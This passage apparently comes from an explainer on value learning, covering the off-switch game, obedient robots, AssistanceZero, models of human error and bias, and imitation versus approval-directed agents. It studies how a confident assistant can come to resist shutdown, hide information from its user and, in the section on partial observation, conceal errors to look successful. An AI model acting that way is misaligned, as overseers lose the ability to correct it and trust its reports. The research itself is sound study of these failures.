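Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to defer only while it can learn something from the human's decision. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it acts on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. If that average favours an action, the robot gains nothing by letting anyone stop it.

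One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way. If the probability really is 0.95, overriding the fallible human has an expected value of 8.5, compared with 7.4 for deferring, and the human gains the difference. But the off switch is meant for cases in which the robot is wrong. If a bad prior led the robot to 0.95 and the true probability is 0.6, acting has an expected value of −2, compared with 3.2 for waiting. Carey (2018) gives examples of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, where a robot with a mistaken model ignores an instruction to shut down.

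Another reply is to keep the robot uncertain about what the human wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) restates the off-switch result and recommends this, along with keeping open the channels through which the user can stop the agent. Starting with a wide range of hypotheses slows the loss of uncertainty, but Bayes' rule still narrows the posterior whenever the evidence is informative. A designer who blocks this narrowing has added a separate safeguard, and that safeguard, rather than the robot's own estimate of the human's utility, then protects the switch.

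People may also care about staying in charge for its own sake. If overriding the human carries a penalty of more than 1.1, the robot in the last row of the table should wait rather than act (8.5 − 1.1 = 7.4). This is a plausible description of what people want, but the robot must learn the penalty's size from the same people through the same model, so a model that overestimates the value of the action could also underestimate the penalty.

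The off-switch game gives a reason for a robot to defer to humans early on, when it knows little, but offers much less protection against a robot that is confident and mistaken.

### Orders from a fallible human

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. If the human always orders the best action, the best robot always obeys. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far can do better than one that follows each order literally. The inferring robot can always choose to obey, so with a correct model it can't do worse on average, and it does better whenever the earlier orders show that the latest one is probably a mistake.

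For example, a human might tell the courier before each delivery whether to cross the lawn, with each order having an independent 20% chance of being wrong. A courier that obeys each order is right on 80% of deliveries, while one that follows the majority of the last five orders is right on 94%.

This depends on the model being right. Suppose the human wants the courier off the lawn when the grass is wet, which is two days in five, and the courier's model doesn't include wet grass. The human still gives the wrong order 20% of the time, so 56% of the orders are to cross (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The courier concludes that crossing is fine and that orders to stay off are mistakes, and it becomes more certain of this as it receives more orders. It crosses every day and is right on 60% of them, while an obedient courier is right on 80%.

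Such a courier could notice a problem, because it overrules 44% of the orders although the human's error rate in its own model is 20%. Milli and colleagues also study how robots can start to detect a wrong model, and they favour robots that decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

### When the human cannot see everything

The human in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth, but real people often see only part of what an assistant does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant that shares the human's goal sometimes has a reason to hide something from them.

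In one case the assistant hides information to find out what the human wants. If the courier's map shows a fence round the lawn, the human's choice of the paving doesn't reveal whether they prefer it to the grass. If the courier leaves the fence off the map, the choice does reveal their preference. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant has this incentive to hide information when the human decides only by immediate results. The incentive disappears if the human plays the game optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences.

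A second incentive comes from modelling people as Boltzmann-rational. For example, crossing the lawn might be worse for a human than taking the paving by 6 on dry days and by 18 on wet ones, with both kinds of day equally common. At β = 0.5, a human who knows the weather crosses by mistake on 4.7% of dry days and almost never on wet ones, losing 0.14 per walk on average. A human who doesn't know the weather acts on the average difference of 12, crosses by mistake 0.25% of the time, and loses only 0.03 per walk on average. By this calculation, the courier should hide the weather forecast. But a real person might well be no more careless on dry days, and then hiding the forecast would not help.

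Emmons and colleagues also prove that the best assistant must sometimes hide information from the human, even when the human plays optimally and an otherwise equivalent action would hide nothing. With two players, hiding something can itself convey a message, whereas a single rational decision-maker is never worse off with more information. If the courier has no other signal, turning the map face down could be the agreed warning that a gate is locked. Sharing a goal with the human is therefore not enough to make an assistant transparent.

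### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both can move, place blocks of several types, and break blocks. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 point for each incorrect one.

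An assistant that thinks a block belongs somewhere with probability p therefore expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from placing it, which is positive only when p is above 50%. This helps explain why a standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), failed. PPO adjusts a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it scores better by placing none, and the assistants learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

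AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Chess has known rules, but the assistant is given neither the reward nor the human's next action, so its network also predicts both.

1. From the history so far, the network gives probabilities for the block type at each position in the finished house and for the human's next action. It also suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates how well the rest of the game will go.
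2. The search tries out an assistant action and draws a human action from the predictions.
3. It scores the pair of actions by their average reward over the predicted goals, Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)·P(θ | history), and continues from the resulting state.
4. After many such trials, the assistant tends to take the actions that the search tried most often.
5. Training moves the network's suggestions towards the search's choices, and its predictions towards what the human did and what the blueprint contained.

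Step 3 averages over a posterior in the same way the courier does. A simulated human working alone placed or broke 200 blocks. The best PPO assistant saved the human 9 of those actions and built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero saved 42 and built 27%. AssistanceZero did just as well when the search was turned off after training, so its advantage came from training rather than extra computation at each move.

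The assistant also needs a simulated human to train with, one that behaves like real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people, predicted their actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. Behavioural clones predicted people well but finished at most 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people, apparently because small errors accumulated. The model they chose, piKL, searches for rewarding actions but starts from a clone's predictions. It predicted people almost as well as the clone and finished 91% of the house.

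They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool does. The "fine-tuned" one then learned to copy an expert human assistant. All three worked with the piKL model on new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
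|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself.

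This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat the usual way of training assistants. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of an expert to copy, and the comparison included no assistant trained by RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues say does not transfer easily to this task. A person comparing single actions would struggle to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

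AssistanceZero also trained on thousands of practice games that could be scored against the true blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language model could train similarly, with a second model playing a user who has a hidden task and a third judging whether the conversation completed it. For a coding assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the simulated user can't see, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. The designer would still have to supply realistic tasks and convincing simulated users.

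## Allowing for the human's limited competence

The Minecraft experiment used a simulated builder whose error rate could be measured. A real user's error rate is unknown, so an agent at the fifth level has to estimate how far to trust the user. That estimate can change what the agent does even when the evidence stays the same.

When the courier crossed the lawn on its new delivery, it had assumed a fairly careless human (β = 0.5), which put the probability of hypothesis A, that the human minds the lawn, at 88.9%. If it assumes a more careful human (β = 1), the human's same walk on the paving raises that probability to 98.2%. Crossing the lawn then has an expected cost of 12 + 0.982 × 10 = 21.82, so the courier takes the 21 paved steps instead.

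The value of a question also depends on competence. For the β = 0.5 courier, asking about the lawn was worth 0.89 steps because the answer was sure to be right. If answers are right only with probability q, obeying a mistaken "keep off" wastes nine steps, so the question is worth

0.889·q − 0.111·9·(1 − q)

This makes the question worth 0.51 steps if the answer is right 80% of the time. If the answer is right less than about 53% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because even "keep off" would not change the courier's route. A courier that wrongly believed every answer would overrate the question. If answers are 80% accurate and interrupting the human is as bad as 0.7 extra steps, it would still ask and end up 0.19 steps worse off on average than if it had not asked.

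### Programming by Feedback

The 2014 paper that introduced the scale of levels also describes a working system that allows for its user's mistakes. As in APRIL, the user compares each new behaviour with the best one so far, and the agent learns the weights w in the utility w·y, where y is the list of numbers that describes a behaviour.

Akrour and colleagues assume that mistakes happen only when two behaviours are close in utility. If z = w·(y − y′) is the lead of behaviour y over behaviour y′, the probability that the user prefers y is

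- 0 if z < −δ
- (δ + z) / 2δ if z is between −δ and δ
- 1 if z > δ

The threshold δ measures the user's incompetence in units of utility. A user with a δ of 5 steps never misjudges which of two routes is better when they differ by more than 5 steps, and is equally likely to choose either of two equally good routes.

The agent doesn't know δ, so it treats every value from 0 to some limit M as equally likely. It also allows δ to change from one answer to the next, because the user may change their mind or hand over to someone else. With a fixed δ, a single unusually large mistake could prevent the agent from identifying a utility function that fits all the other answers. Averaging over δ gives, for z between −M and M,

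P(y preferred) = 1/2 + (z / 2M)·(1 + log(M/|z|))

Beyond those limits the probability is 0 or 1. The agent starts with all weights equally likely and multiplies together one such factor for each answer to get the posterior over w.

For the courier, suppose M is 10 steps and the human compares the two routes of the original walk. The paving leads by 6 if A is true and trails by 4 if B is true. The formula gives a probability of preferring the paving of 95.3% under A and 11.7% under B, and a posterior for A of 89.1%. The Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5 gives almost the same numbers. The models differ when the gap is large. At a gap of 12 steps, the Boltzmann human still errs once in about 400 choices, but the other model rules out a mistake. If the human makes one anyway, the probability of the true utility function falls to zero and stays there.

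The agent again chooses its next behaviour by looking for a high expected utility of selection (EUS). The user's mistakes lower the EUS by at most M/19.64, or about half a step when M is 10. The loss is greatest when the gap is medium, because mistakes are then both common and large enough to matter. Since the loss is limited, the agent ignores future mistakes during the search, although its posterior allows for past ones. The search has four steps.

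1. Draw one utility function at random from the posterior and find the best policy for it.
2. Suppose the user preferred that policy's behaviour to the best so far, and compute the posterior that would result.
3. Find the best policy for the average weights of that new posterior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until EUS stops rising.

Akrour and colleagues prove that EUS never falls from one round to the next. The search can still get stuck, so they restarted it ten times from different random draws. Each round solves an ordinary planning problem for a single utility function. On most of the test problems, a whole run took less than a minute of computing time.

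| Task | What the agent had to do | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 25 cells | Reach the rewarding cells, although half of its moves fail | 30 |
| Cart and pole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 2 |
| Bicycle | Keep its balance, using a neural network with 210 weights | 15 |
| Nao humanoid robot, 13 states | Reach a target posture at least 5 actions away | 10 |
| Nao humanoid robot, 20 states | Reach a target posture at least 10 actions away | 24 |

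An earlier method by Wilson and colleagues needed about 15 comparisons for the cart and about 20 for a simpler version of the bicycle. These low numbers depend heavily on how the designers described behaviour. One of the cart's nine features measured time spent close to the balanced position, so the agent only had to learn that this feature mattered. The grid's description listed the time spent in each cell but not which cells were neighbours, and Akrour and colleagues blame this for the slow learning there.

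### When the agent misjudges the user

In the grid, a program simulated the user, so Akrour and colleagues could vary both the user's true limit M and the limit that the agent assumed. The quality of the policies depended mainly on the user's true competence and less on the agent's estimate of it. But when the agent underestimated the user's competence, the same simulated user made more mistakes.

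This happened because mistakes depend on the question as well as the person. An agent that distrusts the answers learns slowly and keeps showing poor behaviours, which are hard to tell apart. An agent that rightly trusts a competent user learns faster and soon shows behaviours that are easier to compare, so the user makes fewer mistakes and the agent learns faster still. Early comparisons therefore matter most. The cart took only two comparisons at every setting, which was too few for the effect to develop.

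In every experiment, the agent either judged the user's competence correctly or underestimated it, so the effect of overestimating it wasn't tested. Overestimating could well be worse, because the agent permanently rules out the true utility function if the user makes a mistake on a gap larger than the limit the agent assumes. The results are a reason not to distrust users by default, but they don't show that trusting them too much is safe.

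The exact shape of the error curve may matter less. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) uses a cruder model, in which the user picks the better path with a fixed probability however similar the paths are, as in the courier's first calculation. The simulated users made more mistakes on similar paths, but the method still performed well. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) learns one person's tastes from comparisons and uses a similar reliability parameter, on the grounds that people easily misjudge two similar responses.

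### Several judges of different quality

Developers of language models usually collect judgments from many people, some of them more careful than others. It is possible to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct answers. If two annotators make mistakes independently and are right with probabilities r₁ and r₂, the rate a₁₂ at which they agree satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)·(2r₂ − 1)

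Three annotators give three such equations, enough to find all three reliabilities. For example, if the first and second agree on 74% of comparisons, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, the reliabilities are 90%, 80% and 60%.

Bayes' rule then weights each vote by the annotator's reliability. If the first annotator disagrees with the other two, the first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for one answer, and the other two votes together give odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 for the other. The combined odds are 9 to 6, so the first annotator is right 60% of the time, and a simple majority vote would pick the less likely answer.

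The calculation works only if we assume that most annotators are better than chance, because reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same rates of agreement as 90%, 80% and 60%. We must also assume that their mistakes are independent. If all three annotators are impressed by long answers, they will agree more often, and the calculation will rate them as more reliable than they are. Genuine differences in taste look like mistakes, so they make annotators seem less reliable than they are.

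### Errors that do not average out

Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish competence from consistency, so a user who makes the same mistake every time looks perfectly competent to it. More data corrects for random mistakes but makes an agent more confident in the conclusions it draws from systematic ones.

A simple cause of systematic error is that the human never considered one of the options. Suppose the courier thinks there is an even chance that the human doesn't know people can cross the lawn. A human who doesn't know takes the paving whatever they think about grass, so the first walk raises the probability of A only to 64%. If the human repeats the walk, the probability peaks at about 65%, because each further walk makes it more likely that the human doesn't know about the lawn. A courier that assumes the human knows reaches 98.5% after two walks.

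People may also be unable to do what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot compares this attempt with every movement the arm could make, it concludes that the person wants to spill coffee, because most of the alternatives spill less. If it compares the attempt only with clumsier ones that spill more, it correctly concludes that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

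The robot can't expect a person to demonstrate everything they can do. If someone could either tilt the cup or flip it over, and chose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations would be at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot generate the alternatives itself, by adding noise to the demonstration or simplifying it. Assuming that people always pick their best available option, they prove that a robot that overestimates what a person can do may become certain of the wrong reward, whereas one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. Their approach is safer but can still go wrong, because someone who tilts the cup slightly on purpose, to pour, may look like someone who failed to hold it level.

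### Temptation and false beliefs

Some people know all their options and still act against their own plans. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, most people choose the $110, but on the 30th day some of them switch to the $100. Psychologists model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience.

For example, a walker with k = 1 might value a donut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. At the start, the donut shop is 3 steps away and the café 5, so the donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 10/6 = 1.67. The walker sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café 10/3 = 3.3, so the walker goes in. The usual discount factor γ can't produce this reversal because it keeps the ratio between the two values constant during the walk.

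*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that allows for such behaviour. It distinguishes naive walkers, who don't foresee their own change of mind, from sophisticated ones, who do and may take a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The program uses Bayes' rule to compute a joint posterior over the walker's utilities, beliefs, impatience, type and level of random error. In one test, a walker went to the donut shop twice and to the café once. An ordinary method concludes that the walker prefers donuts, but the program gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café.

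The program also allows for false beliefs. If someone takes a long route that passes a closed noodle shop, they may be avoiding donuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations for similar routes in which the walker was known to have accurate information, and temptation was rated highest. This shows that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, although people could be wrong about the walker too.

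Evans, in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, gives the example of someone who smokes every week but wants to quit. He points out that inverse reinforcement learning can be wrong by any amount in simple, ordinary situations like this one, and that a method that models the bias correctly can recover the true preferences. The difficulty is knowing which bias a person has.

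### Choices that depend on the menu

The set of options can also affect a choice between two of them. Suppose 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% prefer a trip to London, both with free coffee. Then a travel agent adds a London trip without the coffee, and 40% now choose London with coffee. The Boltzmann rule can't explain this because it keeps the ratio between Paris and London with coffee the same whatever the other options are, so an extra option can only lower the share of each.

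*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu et al., 2024) uses an explanation from cognitive science in which people have stable preferences but perceive them through noise. A person gets a rough impression of each option's overall value and also compares the options feature by feature, with occasional mistakes. They then choose the option that seems best given both kinds of evidence. For example, London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and this comparison is some evidence that London with coffee is a good choice in general.

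Exact calculations with this model take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They tested the approximate model on human choices between hotels, cars, rental properties and voting districts. On three of the four datasets, one or both versions of their model predicted choices significantly better than the Bradley-Terry model and two variants of it. On the car dataset, an existing variant of Bradley-Terry did best.

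In the voting district data, people had said which of two districts looked more compact, and small groups had separately ranked larger sets. De Peuter and colleagues inferred a utility function from the paired choices and measured how well it reproduced the rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

| Model of choice | Prediction error on new choices (lower is better) | Agreement with the separate rankings |
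|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| Noisy perception | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| Noisy perception plus learned context effects | 3,276 | 0.525 |

The noisy-perception model predicted choices only 2% better than Bradley-Terry but recovered a much better utility function. Two models can thus predict choices almost equally well but imply different things about what people value. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison used only six sets of rankings and the newer models needed some prior information about their parameters to do this well.

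### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a careful judge can only judge what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the standard model of preference judgments to people who observe only part of an agent's behaviour. The human forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected values under that belief:

P(first preferred) = σ(β·(E[G | what they saw of the first] − E[G | what they saw of the second]))

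where G is the true value of everything the agent did. Standard training ignores the difference between seeing and guessing, so it rewards the agent for how good its behaviour looks.

Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If the screen shows no messages, the human thinks there is a 70% chance that the installation worked (worth 5) and a 30% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error (worth −5). The human therefore estimates the expected value of a screen with no messages as 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.

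| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the human's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds silently | 5 | 2 |
| Succeeds and prints a long log, which costs 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | 2 |

Training on this human's judgments teaches the assistant to hide the error when it fails, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation", and to print needless logs when it succeeds, which they call "overjustification". They prove that if what happened fully determines what the human sees, any policy this training favours must show at least one of the two unless it is truly optimal. The assistant need not intend to deceive. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the result already assumes an unlimited number of them.

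Training can work better if it includes a model of what the human believes. In the example, a system given the 70% figure could infer that silence is a mixture of two outcomes. Lang and colleagues show that the judgments then sometimes determine the true values up to a constant. In other cases some ambiguity remains, sometimes enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies. Their experiments suggest that modelling the human's view can improve results, but this requires knowing what the human believes, which is hard to find out.

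The same problem arises when an agent is more capable than its judge. A person who can read every line of a proof but can't follow it is in much the same position as one who never saw it, and may prefer a convincing proof to a correct one. Lang and colleagues also expect people to need more and more time to check an assistant's work as its tasks become more complex. They mention letting evaluators question an AI system about what it knows, but consider this an unsolved problem.

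### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

All these methods rely on someone having correctly guessed what kind of mistakes the person makes. Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an agent can't work out both a person's values and their biases from data alone, however much data it has.

They describe a human by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including the biases. The agent is assumed to know the human's policy π perfectly and has to find a pair with p(R) = π. But every reward function belongs to some such pair, because the planner can ignore its input and always output π.

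It follows that the agent can't limit its losses. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives a short proof. It considers the reward function with the largest gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies. The worst policy for this function is the best for its negative, so any policy the agent follows falls short of the best by at least half that gap on one of the two functions. The human's behaviour is compatible with both.

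Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and find that this preference leads to absurd answers. The table shows these answers for the human on the paving.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the human | What an agent with this reward function does |
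|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows π | Zero everywhere | They want nothing | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the human does | They want to do exactly what they do | Copies the human |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the human does | They hate everything they do | Avoids whatever the human does |
| The true planner with its aim reversed | The true rewards with the signs reversed | They are trying to fail | The worst thing possible |

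The first three explanations need little more than a description of the policy. Any correct explanation also has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the correct explanation will be much longer, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is, and people's judgments about what counts as irrational vary with culture, personality and even the order of the questions. They don't prove that it is longer, and they note that simplicity depends on the programming language. The fourth explanation is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs.

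The theorem is only a weak objection to methods that make some assumption about how people plan. The courier's posterior has depended on such an assumption from the start. If the courier thought that humans were equally likely to have β = 0.5 or β = −0.5 (where a negative β means preferring worse routes), one walk on the paving would have a probability of 50% under both A and B, and the courier would learn nothing from it. If the courier gives the reversed human a probability of only 1%, the posterior for A is 88.2%, almost the original 88.9%. Observing the walk can't justify that 1%, but few people would object to assuming it.

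Mindermann and Armstrong accept this reply and call such assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be learned from observation. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and so must already share some of these assumptions. They hope that a few minimal ones will be enough, but these still need to be stated. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that the program of Evans and colleagues unsurprisingly infers preferences well, since it chooses among only six kinds of planner, none of which tries to fail.

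### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well human biases could be learned with a few assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the human's planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the human's behaviour. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. To rule out explanations in which the person has the opposite rewards and plans to minimise them, they either gave the network some tasks with known rewards or started it as a nearly perfect planner.

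Their 12 simulated demonstrators moved around small grids. Some were naive or sophisticated about temptation, some were short-sighted, and others misjudged risks. Half of them also made random mistakes. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average over all 12 | Perfect demonstrator | Naive demonstrator with random mistakes |
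|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% |
| Network trained to plan by the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Learned planner, nearly perfect at the start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes a nearly perfect human | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% |

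With neither assumption, learning failed completely, as expected from the theorem. With one of them, learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed kind of human. Shah and colleagues are still cautious, because the network itself planned imperfectly. When the demonstrator was perfect, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the result from 86.9% to 98.1%, a bigger gain than learning the bias usually brought.

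That comparison depends on random mistakes. The exact calculation also beat the learned planners for every biased demonstrator who made no random mistakes, even though its model of them was wrong. But it earned just 8.7% for a demonstrator whose only flaw was random mistakes. In these tests, ignoring randomness did far more damage than ignoring a systematic bias. The grids were simple, though, and each method used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than most people would give. Known rewards are also hard to get outside a simulation, because someone has to be sure what a person wanted in those tasks.

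### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human behaviour will be exact, and a small error in the model can cause a large error about the human's values after a single observation. Suppose a courier is 99.99% sure of A and then sees the human cross the lawn, which would be a mistake if A were true. If its model allows for a mistake once in a thousand walks, the probability of A falls to 91%. If its model allows for no mistakes, the probability falls to zero, even though the two models differ about only one walk in a thousand.

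Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using proofs and experiments on simulated and human data. They identified assumptions they consider reasonable under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under these assumptions, improving the model reduces the maximum error in the agent's estimate of what people want.

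An agent can also look for signs that its model is badly wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot infers β along with the human's objective, instead of fixing it in advance. If someone keeps pushing a robot arm down towards the table, and the robot has no hypothesis about distance to the table, the pushes look random under every hypothesis it has. The estimated β is then low for all of them, which suggests that the right hypothesis is missing.

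Suppose the human keeps taking a third route, a paved detour of 16 steps past a bakery where they buy bread, and the courier's hypotheses don't include bread. With β fixed at 0.5, three such walks raise the probability of A to 99.7%, because the detour happens to avoid the lawn. If the courier also considers β = 0, and both values start with equal probability, it becomes 98% sure that its hypotheses don't explain the human's choices. Its probability for A stays at 51%, which is sensible because a trip to buy bread isn't evidence about the human's preferences regarding the grass.

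The courier can't tell from a low β what is missing, or whether anything is. The human might be choosing carelessly, and the courier would have to ask or watch for longer to find out. Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, in which the robot explains the human's behaviour fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and treats the rest as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more hypotheses. A courier that could imagine a human who likes quiet streets might explain every trip to the bakery that way and never suspect that its model was wrong.

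## Arguments for keeping the agent at a lower level

The main argument for leaving an agent less to work out for itself is that one that maximises an inferred utility function searches for whatever scores highest, so it also finds the places where the score is wrong. For example, a courier agent that mistakes people's trips to the bakery for a preference for quiet streets will plan all its routes around that mistake, whereas one that only copies people will walk past the bakery too, which is pointless but harmless. An imitator's errors can accumulate over a long task, but each one starts close to something a person would do.

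### Copycats and approval

*Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines such an agent as one that keeps producing the behaviour that best matches what a reference human would do. Yudkowsky credits the idea to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano calls this kind of agent a copycat in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would in its place.

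Christiano thinks two common objections to copycats are manageable. The first is that a human is never in the machine's situation, but a human can operate the machine by remote control, so that the recorded outputs are ones the machine could produce. The second is that the human may be bad at the task, but the copycat can imitate a human who has help from another AI system. For example, one system could handle a robot's basic movements while the human directs it, and a second system could learn to imitate the pair.

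He considers a third problem much more serious. Suppose a human stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the other 5%. The robot can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or knock them over just as the human does.

| Behaviour | How often the human does it | Can the robot do it? | Human's rating (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the blocks in 3 seconds | 95% | no | 10 |
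| Stacks the blocks in 10 seconds | never | yes | 8 |
| Knocks the pile over | 5% | yes | 0 |

The human knocks the pile over on 5% of attempts and never stacks slowly. By most natural measures, the robot therefore imitates the human best by knocking the pile over every time. We want the robot to stack slowly, so "never do anything I wouldn't do" is the wrong requirement here. The human could demonstrate slow stacking, but only after someone has noticed what the robot can and can't do.

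Christiano's other proposal, the approval-directed agent, handles this case. It chooses

a* = argmax over a of E[the rating the human would give to a after thinking it over]

and therefore stacks the blocks slowly. An approval-directed agent learns a score, like an agent at the third level, but the score belongs to the action itself and not to the outcome. The human's judgment decides whether the action makes sense in the long run. If a courier finds a route through the flower bed, it takes that route only if it expects the human to approve, even if the route would serve some inferred goal well.

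An agent trained on approval might learn to choose actions that only look good. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool their user, and imitation suits powerful ones, which can match human behaviour. Real systems tend to be better than people at some things and worse at others, so neither method suits them fully. A learned model of approval is a reward model, and an agent that optimises it hard enough can exploit its errors.

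### Taylor and Christiano on a machine that learns values

A "value-learning sovereign", the opposite of a copycat, infers what people value and then pursues it without waiting for orders. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to specify one and discussed the attempt with Christiano.

Taylor started from the premise that people's values concern the world as they understand it. A human thinks of "the lawn", while the courier's model might contain soil moisture, root depth and the pressure under each wheel. Suppose the courier has somehow learned the human's picture of the world, the human's utility function U_H over that picture, and how the human makes decisions. Taylor considered three ways to use this knowledge.

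1. Do what the human would do.
2. Search for the plan that looks best in the human's picture of the world.
3. Translate the human's values into the machine's own picture and search for the best plan there.

The third option needs a translation φ that turns each history ω in the machine's picture into probable histories in the human's:

U_machine(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

Only this option makes full use of a machine that predicts better than people, but it depends on φ being right for every plan the machine might consider, because the search will favour plans that φ makes look better than they are. If φ counts a lawn as intact whenever it looks green from above, the courier can ruin the roots. The second option avoids the translation and resembles an approval-directed agent, but it relies on the human's predictions, including the wrong ones. Taylor was pessimistic. She thought the most powerful versions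 would require something close to a complete science of human thinking and an extremely reliable translation.

Christiano objected to an earlier step, inferring values from behaviour. He doubted that anyone could separate a person's values from their mistakes, even with unlimited behavioural data, and thought the problem was probably ill-posed. He preferred to avoid every approach that depends on solving it. He also argued that if people, with help, could build models of the world as good as the machine's, they could probably make equally good plans, and then imitating them would be enough. Taylor also saw few promising ways to attack the inference problem directly, but she still considered the translation problem worth studying because a machine with a concrete physical task has to solve it too.

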